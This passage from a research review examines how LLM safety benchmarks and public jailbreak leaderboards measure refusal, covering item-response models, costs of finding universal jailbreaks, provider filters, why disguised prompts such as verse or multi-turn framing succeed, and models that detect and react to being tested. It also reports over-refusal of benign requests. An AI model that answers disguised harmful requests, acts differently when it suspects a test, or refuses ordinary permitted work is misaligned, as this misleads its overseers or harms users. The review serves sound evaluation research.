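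When the instruction applied to every request, the trait estimate rose by a median of 1.69 logits (the units of $\theta$ in the earlier formula) and by as much as 3.94. For a request with a discrimination of 1 that a model refuses half the time, a rise of 1.69 increases the refusal rate to 84%. The models have a spread of about 1 on this scale, so the same rise would lift an average model above roughly 95% of the others. The estimate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and a company that adds its own instructions is, for this purpose, using a different system from the one on the leaderboard.

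The experiment also has some bearing on invariance because it gives the same models the same requests in two contexts. Rivera and colleagues calculated a *person-fit* statistic, which flags a set of answers that is improbable for a model at its estimated trait level, such as refusing the hard requests while answering the easy ones. They set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models. Under two of the three wordings of the instruction, the statistic flagged 4 of 21 runs. In most of those runs, a cautious model looked much like an ordinary model with a higher trait, as expected if the instruction had shifted every request about equally. Under the third wording, which added an incentive, the statistic flagged 7 of 10 runs. The check is weak because a model that refuses nearly everything leaves little pattern to examine.

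HarmBench has no harmless requests, so the experiment can't show whether the cautious models became better at spotting harm or just stricter. A smaller test by Weidener and colleagues suggests that at least one model just became stricter. They gave five models 36 of their biology prompts under several standing instructions, including one to refuse when in doubt. With that instruction, the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 0.6% to 86.7%. A third of the prompts were benign, so even if Nova Pro refused all the rest, it must have refused at least 60% of the benign ones.

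The instruction also changed the models' order. Nova Pro moved from last of the five to second, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all the instructions, the refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by less than 7 percentage points, while those of DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large 3 varied by about 27 and 36. An instruction that makes every model more cautious can therefore still change their order, because some models respond to it far more than others.

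### Is the trait just capability?

General ability could also be the common factor. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then correlated it with each safety benchmark. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For TruthfulQA the correlation was 0.81, about as high as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the two main US college entrance exams. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

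Refusal under attack, by contrast, correlated negatively with capability. For three kinds of attack on HarmBench requests, the correlations were between -0.28 and -0.43, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly less likely to refuse. With 26 models, the weaker correlations could be due to chance, but the results do rule out the simple idea that such scores only measure capability.

Later studies mostly found a weak link, though they differed on its direction. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone AI agents are to unsafe actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 had a slightly lower average score for avoiding harm than Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared scores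 on two knowledge tests with resistance to disguised prompts and found a correlation of 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41.

These findings may explain the odd negative correlation (-0.56) between TruthfulQA and the humanities benchmark in the IRT study. Models that do better on the first tend to do worse on the second. If TruthfulQA partly measures ability, more able models may do worse on the humanities benchmark because they understand a scholarly disguise well enough to answer the request inside it. Bisconti and colleagues similarly suggested that the small models that resisted requests in verse may not have understood them well enough to answer. But Ren and colleagues used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, while Rivera and colleagues scored written answers, so the link with ability may not hold for both.

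### A second IRT study and a test on agents

In the other large IRT study, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted one trait to each of six benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 models. They did not compare the traits across benchmarks, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the three factors. Their trait estimates put the models in nearly the same order as the raw scores, with correlations of at least 0.97. This is almost inevitable because both come from the same answers, so it can't show that a benchmark measures only one thing.

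Both teams found that a few items can stand in for a whole benchmark. For HarmBench, Spagliardi and colleagues needed 17 items to reproduce the ranking with a correlation of 0.90, and Rivera and colleagues needed about ten for a similar result. Their results differ on whether the choice of items matters. In the first study, 17 random HarmBench items did as well as chosen ones, while in the second, ten chosen items estimated scores with clearly less error than ten random ones. A short test has the same limits as the full benchmark, and Rivera and colleagues say that reproducing a benchmark doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

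Spagliardi and colleagues also claim that IRT separates models whose scores bunch near the top. On one set of 1,000 recorded attacks, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their trait estimates ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread arises because the S-curve is flat near 100%, so small differences in score, including noise, become large differences in the estimate. There is a real difference between a model that gave 43 unsafe answers (a score of 0.957) and one that gave a single unsafe answer (0.999). But a second unsafe answer from the better model would mean very little and still move its estimate noticeably.

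The two teams agree on the main question. Spagliardi and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that safety may not be a single trait, since a model could refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads while working.

Wang and colleagues' results for 18 models from 2024 and 2025 fit this suspicion. One of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, gives a model with access to tools harmful tasks to carry out, and another, InjecAgent, tests resistance to injected instructions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is -0.24, which unrelated abilities could easily produce in a sample this small. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm and the second-worst on InjecAgent. It may have done well on AgentHarm because it was unable to complete the tasks, since a failed attempt counts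 as safe. In a third test, in which models labelled records of agents' behaviour, it called 96% of the harmless records unsafe.

Wang and colleagues also show how a small sample can mislead. Among their first seven models, those that were safer on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless records (a correlation of -0.64), which looked like the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

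Their strongest result supports transfer. They sent 50 forbidden requests to the models under three published disguises and compared the results with those from AgentHarm. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjustment for the knowledge tests, so models that refused more of the disguised requests in a chat also tended to do less harm as agents. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests relied on judges from OpenAI. With one disguise alone, a roleplay, the correlation was only 0.50. Half of the models refused every request in that form, so they all got the same score.

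## Public safety leaderboards that add adversarial prompts

By late 2026, several public leaderboards were testing models with *adversarial prompts*, meaning prompts built to get past a model's refusals, such as disguised prompts. Three of them, from Artificial Analysis, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, measure robustness in different units: a composite score, a rate per attempt and a price in dollars.

### One score from five tests

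Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the index covers 56 models and combines four public tests with one of the company's own. The public tests are FORTRESS, Scale AI's test of national security and public safety risks; CyberSecEval, Meta's set of cybersecurity tests; OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful; and Iris Safety. The company's own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, measures whether models still refuse when prompts use common adversarial techniques.

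The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgment or context. This largely avoids the problem that arose with patients and physicians, but it also makes the test narrower than the name "Safety Index" suggests.

To avoid rewarding models that refuse everything, the index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the share of harmless requests that a model answers. The refusal rate gets more weight. In the hypothetical example below, it counts for 70% of the score, and direct and adversarial prompts contribute equally to it.

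| Model | Refuses direct prompts | Refuses adversarial prompts | Answers harmless requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 60% | 90% | 83 |
| B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 83 |

The models tie, although A refuses far fewer requests when the prompts are adversarial and B hardly changes. A buyer would want B if they expect determined attackers, but might want A if they expect mostly honest users.

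Readers can learn about transfer from the index only by comparing each model's rank on AA-Safety-Adversarial with its rank on the public tests of harmful requests. OR-Bench doesn't belong in that comparison because refusing lowers a model's score on it. Scale AI's experts wrote the original FORTRESS prompts to be adversarial, so the public tests don't contain only direct prompts. Agreement between the two ranks could therefore partly reflect adversarial wording in both sets of prompts.

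### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes two misuse benchmarks, one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons. Each covers 54 models and uses single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The headline figure is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. The table shows this figure for three models from November 2026.

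| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models rank in the same order on both subjects, which would happen by chance one time in six. The headline figure also combines single prompts and conversations, and models ranked quite differently on those two in Cisco's tests.

The success rate per attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. In one set of figures from Gray Swan's public attack competitions, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but 26% of the people succeeded at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 94% of people who made a hundred attempts would have succeeded. So either a minority of skilled people produced most of the successes, or many participants gave up after a few messages.

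Repeating a request also helps an attacker less than it would if each attempt were independent. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes (unrelated to Gray Swan's competitions of the same name). Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents. The least safe model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If the five attempts were independent, at least one would succeed for 95% of requests, but the actual figure was 68.3%. Models tend to fail on the same requests each time, so calculating how often an attacker who retries would succeed requires the results for each request as well as the overall rate per attempt.

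### What an attack costs

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched its leaderboard in July 2026 with four closed models. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that works reliably, rather than reporting a failure rate. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester added 500 hand-picked combinations. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. An attack is *universal* if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

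The cost estimate assumes an attacker who works through the random attacks one at a time, gives each a quick check, and thoroughly tests only those that pass:

$$\text{cost} = \bar c \times \big[K_1 + \bar s\,(K - K_1)\big] \times \frac{V}{\sum_v w_v} \times R$$

$\bar c$ is the average price of one query, and $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the quick check. $K_1$ is the number of queries in the quick check (8), and $K$ is the number needed to confirm that an attack is reliable (103). $V$ is the number of attacks in the pool and $w_v$ is the chance that attack $v$ passes both stages, so the fraction is the number of attacks the attacker can expect to try. $R$ raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-copies of each other.

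Suppose a query costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks pass the quick check, one in 50 is universal, and none are near-copies. The attacker needs an average of 17.5 queries per attack and expects to try 50 attacks, which costs about $44. If only one attack in 500 were universal, the cost would be about $440.

| Model | Universal attacks, random (of 1,000) | Universal attacks, hand-picked (of 500) | Estimated cost |
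|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

A cost in dollars is easier to understand than log-odds, and it accounts for repeated attempts. But it also depends on the price of using the model. If a developer doubled its prices, its model would cost twice as much to break, even if it refused no more than before. The estimate also depends on how the attacker works. Without the quick check, the median cost of breaking Grok 4.5 across the five areas rises from $164 to $925. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

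The test gives a price of $14,000 when all 1,000 random attacks fail. That price is calculated as if about three had worked, a standard upper limit for a count of zero. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore get the same price, and the test doesn't show which is harder to break. Direct prompts also fail to distinguish models when every model refuses nearly all of them.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less careful than the full report by Timm and colleagues. According to the post, $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area, and $24 was enough for cyber alone. In the full report, Timm and colleagues found no universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology and put the cyber cost at $206.

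### What the direct prompts predicted

Timm and colleagues also sent the same 360 requests ten times each as direct prompts, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had identical scores on direct prompts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $278 to break, while no attack broke GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the clearest example so far of direct prompts failing to separate two models that differ greatly under attack, because the requests, the judge and the testing period were nearly the same for both.

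The direct prompts correctly identified Grok 4.5 as the weakest model, but only through half of the requests. All 15 that it answered were technical questions that didn't state a purpose. In the other half, 180 requests, the harmful intent was obvious and every model scored a perfect zero. A developer that tested only with those 180 would have had no warning about either of the weaker models.

The judge probably didn't create these differences, because it missed about as many successful attacks for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Grok 4.3, an earlier model that stood in for Grok 4.5 when the judge was checked against human labels. In that check, which covered 600 replies, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true number of universal attacks is likely higher than the table shows.

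Results transferred to some extent between the two sets of attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, random attacks succeeded most in the same areas as hand-picked ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten combinations of model and area. This high agreement is unsurprising because both sets used the same 67 techniques.

FAR.AI's earlier *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. The same model scored 0.98 out of 1 on SimpleSafetyTests.

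### Filters against model refusals

A closed model usually comes with filters that its provider runs around it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 review, classes safety training as a model-level safeguard and monitoring as a deployment-level one. A refusal score can reflect either. If a filter blocks a share $b$ of harmful requests and the model refuses a share $r$ of those that get through, then

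$$P(\text{unsafe answer}) = (1-b)(1-r)$$

If $b$ is 100%, the chance of an unsafe answer is zero whatever the model would have done, so the result contains no information about $r$.

This happened with Claude Fable 5. Timm and colleagues recorded how often the provider rejected a direct prompt before the model produced anything. The averages below come from their figures for each area.

| Model | Direct prompts blocked, all areas | Direct prompts blocked, biology |
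|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 90% |
| Grok 4.5 | 25% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 99% |

Claude Fable 5's perfect score on direct prompts therefore measures Anthropic's filter. The model might have refused all 360 requests by itself, but the filter blocked them first.

Biology was the most heavily filtered area for the other three models, and the only area in which no universal attack worked on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Filters may well explain why none worked. In biology, ten universal attacks from the hand-picked set worked on Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5, while in the other four areas the newer model did the same or worse. This looks like the effect of a safeguard specific to biology, and is hard to explain by a general increase in the model's tendency to refuse.

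A filter that blocks direct prompts won't necessarily catch the same requests in disguise. Grok 4.5's provider blocked 39% of the direct chemical prompts, but chemistry was still the cheapest area in which to break the model. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every chemical attack even though its provider blocked hardly any of the direct chemical prompts, so the model's own refusals or later checks on its answers must have stopped most of the attacks.

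The Artificial Analysis index lists closed and open-weight models in one column. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, with their filters, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The company says this is how a motivated attacker would reach each model. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters out, so the comparison is fair as a measure of how much help an attacker could get.

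The comparison is misleading as a measure of how well developers have trained their models to refuse, because a closed model can score higher than an open one thanks to a good filter, even if its training is worse. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed systems, but that ratio doesn't show how much of the difference is due to filters. A bank that runs an open-weight model behind its own filter would also be using a system that the index hasn't tested.

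Artificial Analysis reports separately whether the service or the model refused, which helps. It would help more to also test open-weight models behind a standard filter and closed models with their filters switched off, though the second test would need the developers' cooperation. FAR.AI and Arena avoid the problem by each testing only one kind of system. FAR.AI tests closed models with their filters, and Arena tests open-weight models without filters.

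### Do the leaderboards agree?

FAR.AI's ranking is too small for a useful rank correlation with any other. It has only four models, and the top two tie. Adding the three older models that Timm and colleagues tested helps little, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal attacks, which leaves four of the seven tied. The three November models in Gray Swan's table are all newer than FAR.AI's test. Both leaderboards put OpenAI's models ahead of Google's, but they would agree on the order of two developers half the time by chance.

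The Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan leaderboards are large enough for a proper comparison. The adversarial component of the Safety Index is a better score to use than the overall index, because it is closer to what Gray Swan measures and the overall index also rewards answers to harmless requests. Closed and open-weight models would need separate correlations. Otherwise the two leaderboards could agree simply because systems with filters score higher than systems without them, much as the gap between two groups of developers produced most of the agreement between prose and verse.

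Two tests ranked MiniMax and Moonshot AI in opposite order. In the humanities benchmark, MiniMax's model did much better than Moonshot's on disguised prompts. In Arena's test of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4% of runs, the second-lowest rate, while MiniMax's model had the highest. Both companies had released new models between the tests, so the reversal may reflect changes in training as well as the change of context.

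Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different tests. The HarmBench scores on Stanford's HELM leaderboard come only from direct prompts, without the attacks that Mazeika and colleagues used.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

For weapons and cyberattacks, the gap between direct and adversarial prompts has probably shrunk since 2025 for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Davies reported in December 2025 that his institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. By July 2026, FAR.AI had run 1,500 attacks without finding a universal one against either company's models. The two sets of tests aren't equivalent, because FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which tend to work best on the most robust models.

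The improvement isn't general. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only one direct prompt in 360, but under hundreds of different attacks it answered at least three-quarters of the requests in an area. That gap is as wide as any from 2025. The improvement also seems to depend on the type of harm. Davies found that biological misuse took 5 hours to elicit, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The humanities benchmark, which covers a much broader range of harms, still showed a very large gap in April 2026.

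The gap also doesn't close just because models become more capable. In Davies' data, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and he credits the gains to developers' investment in safeguards. So a buyer can't assume that a newer or smarter model has a smaller gap.

### The case for one number

The best argument for a single index is that developers otherwise choose their own tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* makes a similar case for the center's own Risk Index, an average of six tests, arguing that running the same tests on every model allows a direct comparison. An index can also discourage over-refusal.

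But a composite score also depends heavily on which tests it includes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its capability index in October, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. New models may account for some of that change, but the company had also replaced or upgraded much of the test. A safety index could shift in the same way, and Gringras's study of scaffolds has shown that an average over different safety tests may generalise poorly.

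In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model eventually refused but had already taken an action, according to 凤凰网科技. If that action did harm, counting the run as a refusal would hide the failure.

An index can keep its headline number and also publish separate results for direct and adversarial prompts. Cisco recommends reporting attack success rates for single prompts and conversations side by side, and manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. In a different index, for models that make decisions, Artificial Analysis (2026) already gives 15% of the weight to whether a model keeps its answers when 120 questions are reworded. A safety index could similarly measure whether a model responds the same way to direct and disguised versions of each harmful request. It would also have to report refusal rates, because a model that answered every harmful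 request in both forms would be perfectly consistent.

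## Why scores change between contexts

A model may refuse a harmful request when a user states it openly but answer it when it is rewritten as a poem. The model may have failed to recognise the harm in the poem, or recognised it but put the literary task first. Either would be a real weakness. But the test item is at fault if the rewriting changed the request or if the answer contains nothing useful. The plain request may also have resembled a test and made the model unusually careful, in which case the plain score overstates the model's safety. A model that doesn't answer the poem may be unable to understand the request, so its low capability looks like safety.

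These explanations can all be true at once, and in different proportions for different models, so any of them could change a ranking.

### Missing the harm, or answering anyway

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt named two ways in which safety training fails. In *mismatched generalization*, a model refuses harmful requests like those in its safety training but doesn't refuse similar requests that look different on the surface. In *competing objectives*, refusal conflicts with another aim, such as completing the user's task, and the model follows that aim instead.

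Bisconti and colleagues use both ideas to explain their results. They attribute the success of verse mainly to mismatched generalization, because models' general training includes a lot of poetry and their safety training includes little. In their account, the tales add a seemingly legitimate task, analysing a plot, which competes with refusal. The researchers concede that both mechanisms probably operate in both cases. Attack success rates can't show which mechanism caused an unsafe answer, because every unsafe answer counts the same.

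If a model fails to recognise the harm in a request, its internal activity should look much as it does for a harmless request, but if it recognises the harm and answers anyway, the activity should still mark the request as harmful. One pattern of activity, called the refusal direction, goes with refusing. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), suppressing this pattern in one model cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so it helps to cause refusals.

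Models seem to represent harm separately from refusal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) builds on a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who compared a model's activity at two neighbouring points in a prompt. Activity at the last word of the instruction reflected whether the instruction was harmful, even if the model went on to comply. Activity at the marker that closes the user's message reflected whether the model would refuse.

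Husieva and Alvarez looked for such patterns in three open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) during three kinds of multi-turn attack. The harm pattern became clearer as the conversations went on, but it aligned only weakly with the pattern that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. This favours competing objectives as the explanation over a failure to recognise harm, since the information about harm was present but had little connection with the outcome.

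The evidence isn't conclusive. Later messages in an attack may be more openly harmful, which would by itself make the harm pattern clearer. Researchers can also detect a pattern that the model doesn't use, and Husieva and Alvarez didn't alter this one to see whether refusals changed. They also describe a 2025 study by Bullwinkel and colleagues that seems to conflict with their finding. As conversations progressed, one model's internal representation of its own replies moved closer to that of harmless replies. Both findings could be right, because a model might represent a user's message as harmful and its own answer as harmless.

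Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, measured the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B over the course of a conversation.

| Point in the attack | Strength of the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | -0.01 |

The paper calls this a monotonic drift, but 94% of the fall had happened by the end of the first turn, which already used a disguise. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the disguise rather than the length of the conversation. Earlier messages still matter. Removing them lowered the attack's failure-inducing rate by 25.5 percentage points, and reordering them while keeping the last message the same also made the model comply less. Something other than the refusal direction must explain part of this effect, because little of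 the fall along that direction happened after the first turn.

Li and colleagues note that harmless technical discussions and creative writing also produce low readings, so a low reading alone isn't a sign of danger. An earlier exchange doesn't always lower the signal much. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a safety method that acts when it detects a refusal signal, putting one harmless exchange before a harmful request reduced detection only from 93.0% to 89.5%.

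Disguises may also work by changing the user's stated purpose. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write fallacious arguments about the same 80 claims under different framings. GPT-5.5 refused nearly every time when the stated purpose was political or manipulative, but almost never when the user asked for coaching. The subject of the claim made little difference. Some of this variation may be appropriate, since a legitimate purpose can change the right response. But framing also affected the models differently. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused at similar rates when asked directly (37.6% and 32.8%), but under the benchmark's "implicit-neutral" framing, Claude refused 67.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 refused 2.0%.

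### When the disguised request is a different request

Rewriting a request as a poem can make it more demanding, as may have happened with some of the poems in the verse study. That would raise the attack success rate even if verse had no effect. A poem can also lose the original request altogether. The model then gives a harmless answer, the judge marks it safe, and verse seems less effective at getting past refusals than it is.

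The tales already contain the harmful material, so part of an unsafe answer may only repeat what the user supplied. To measure how much the model helped, a judge would have to compare the answer with the prompt and count only what was new.

An answer can also comply in form and be useless in practice. *StrongREJECT*, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to deal with this by grading the quality of answers:

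$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two grades run from 0 to 1. If a model answers 10 of 100 direct prompts, with an average score of 0.8 for those answers, and 40 of the disguised versions, with an average of 0.2, its ASR rises from 10% to 40%. But the average score over all 100 prompts is 0.08 in both cases, so the disguise hasn't increased the total help the model gives.

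Something similar can happen in conversations. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a technique from persuasion research in which a person makes a large request, is turned down, and then makes a smaller one. Claude Opus 5 became 36.5 points more likely to answer when the smaller request was only for a verdict, but no model became more likely to answer when it was for operational help. On requests from public benchmarks that the models had refused, the largest increase in answering was 4 points, which could be due to chance, and Opus 5 became slightly more likely to refuse. A test that counted every answer as a failure would therefore show a serious weakness in Opus 5 that a test of practical help would not.

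A fall in refusals doesn't always mean a rise in compliance. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 tasks, each described once as real and once as hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% in the hypothetical version, but compliance hardly moved, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Nearly all of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous answers. Anyone who calculated the attack success rate as 100% minus the refusal rate would have reported a weakness that doesn't appear in the compliance figures.

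Useless answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores. In the attacks by Li and colleagues, between 74% and 96% of HarmBench requests, depending on the model, eventually got an answer with the judge's highest score for violating policy. That score measures how serious a violation is, not how well the instructions would work, but an evasive or empty answer shouldn't receive it.

### Models that cannot read the disguise

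A model has to understand a disguised request before it can give harmful help with it. Ignoring lucky guesses,

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(\text{understands}) \times \big(1 - P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{understands})\big)$$

Suppose a small model understands 40% of the poems and refuses half of those, while a large one understands 95% and refuses 70% of those. The small model has an ASR of 20% and the large one 28.5%, so the small model looks safer even though it refuses a smaller share of the poems it understands. If this is common, larger models should tend to have higher ASRs on disguised prompts, especially hard-to-read ones.

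Bisconti and colleagues report that larger models generally did worse when prompts were in verse, but they found no substantial effect of size in the tales. The average attack success rate for the tales was 71.8% for large models, 72.3% for medium and 66.4% for small. These averages cover only the ten most successful tales, which could hide a difference by pushing every group's rate towards 100%. They also combine models from developers whose safety training differs, so comparing models within a family is more informative.

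| Family, largest model first | ASR in verse | ASR in tales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Mini, Nano | 6%, 4%, 1% | 43%, 35%, 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 5%, 10%, 1% | 47%, 56%, 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 9%, 23% | 57%, 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Scout | 43%, 50% | 88%, 94% |

On prompts written in verse, the GPT-5 models fit the prediction and the Claude models partly fit it. The other two families show the opposite pattern in both tests. The smaller gpt-oss model understood enough of the poems to give unsafe answers to 23% of them, more than twice the larger model's rate, so poor comprehension can't explain the difference between the two.

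Failure to understand the poems also doesn't easily explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 7 unsafe answers when Sonnet 4.5 gave 116. If both models refused equally often when they understood a poem, Haiku would have to understand only about 6% as many poems as Sonnet. That seems very unlikely for a model that can handle ordinary office work and programming. GPT-5 Nano would have to understand about a quarter as many as GPT-5, which is easier to believe but still low.

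Haiku may instead be wary of strange prompts in general. When models refused the tales, they usually declined the analysis in general terms or gave a minimal reply, and even the more resistant models rarely named the harmful content. Bisconti and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were following cautious rules of thumb rather than recognizing the harm. This is weak evidence, because a model can recognize harm without mentioning it.

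The lack of a clear size effect in the tales is at most weak evidence against the decoding explanation. The harmful material in a tale is in ordinary prose, so a small model has less to work out than in a poem full of metaphors. Poor comprehension probably explains some of the low ASRs in verse, but the published figures can't show how many. In those cases, a successor that reads better could be easier to attack even if its safety training hasn't changed.

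### Prompts that look like tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) separates this ability from a model's tendency to check whether it is being tested and act on the result. Only that tendency would change a refusal score, and the paper describes ways of measuring it as still new.

Refusal benchmarks sometimes trigger evaluation awareness, where a model's output suggests that it has recognized a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on benchmarks that included SORRY-Bench. That thinking mentioned a test in 13% to 52% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Real conversations seem to trigger evaluation awareness much less often.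 *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. Signs of evaluation awareness were about as common as in actual use and far rarer than in traditional tests.

The replayed conversations also predicted how models behave after release better than OpenAI's usual tests, which are built from prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between one release and the next, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The usual tests did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Evaluation awareness could explain the difference, but so could the usual tests' deliberately difficult prompts, which are unlike what most users write.

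It's much less clear that suspecting a test makes models refuse more. In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) gave six models prompts from tests and from real use. The models' refusal rates were 7.5 to 13 percentage points higher on the test prompts, and for five of the six the gap was larger than chance would explain. But the gap could exist because test prompts contain more dangerous requests. When Jonnalagadda told the models outright that they were in an evaluation, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate on safety-related prompts rose 5.4 points, Claude Opus 4.7's fell 6.7 points, and the other four showed no clear change.

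Nayan and colleagues ran a more controlled test, giving 35 open-weight models the same 200 HarmBench requests with different remarks added. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Adding a remark that a grader would assess the reply lowered this to 13.2%, as expected if models are more careful when they suspect a test. But a remark that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If models were careful only when they suspected a test, this remark should have increased compliance. A simpler reading is that any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more cautious, much as the explicit instruction to be careful did in Rivera and colleagues' study.

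Experiments that alter a model's internal activity can exaggerate how much suspicion of being tested affects refusals. Feng and colleagues identified neurons in QwQ-32B that were unusually active or unusually quiet when the model wrote about being tested. Holding these neurons at their ordinary level nearly eliminated such remarks and also reduced refusals. But refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4% even on SORRY-Bench questions where the model never mentioned a test, either with or without the intervention. Doing the same to random neurons lowered refusals only to 54.5%.

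The researchers estimate that the missing remarks explain 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from the same neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the effect of the model's unexpressed suspicion. So if refusals drop in an experiment that suppresses evaluation awareness, part of the drop may come from suppressing refusal itself.

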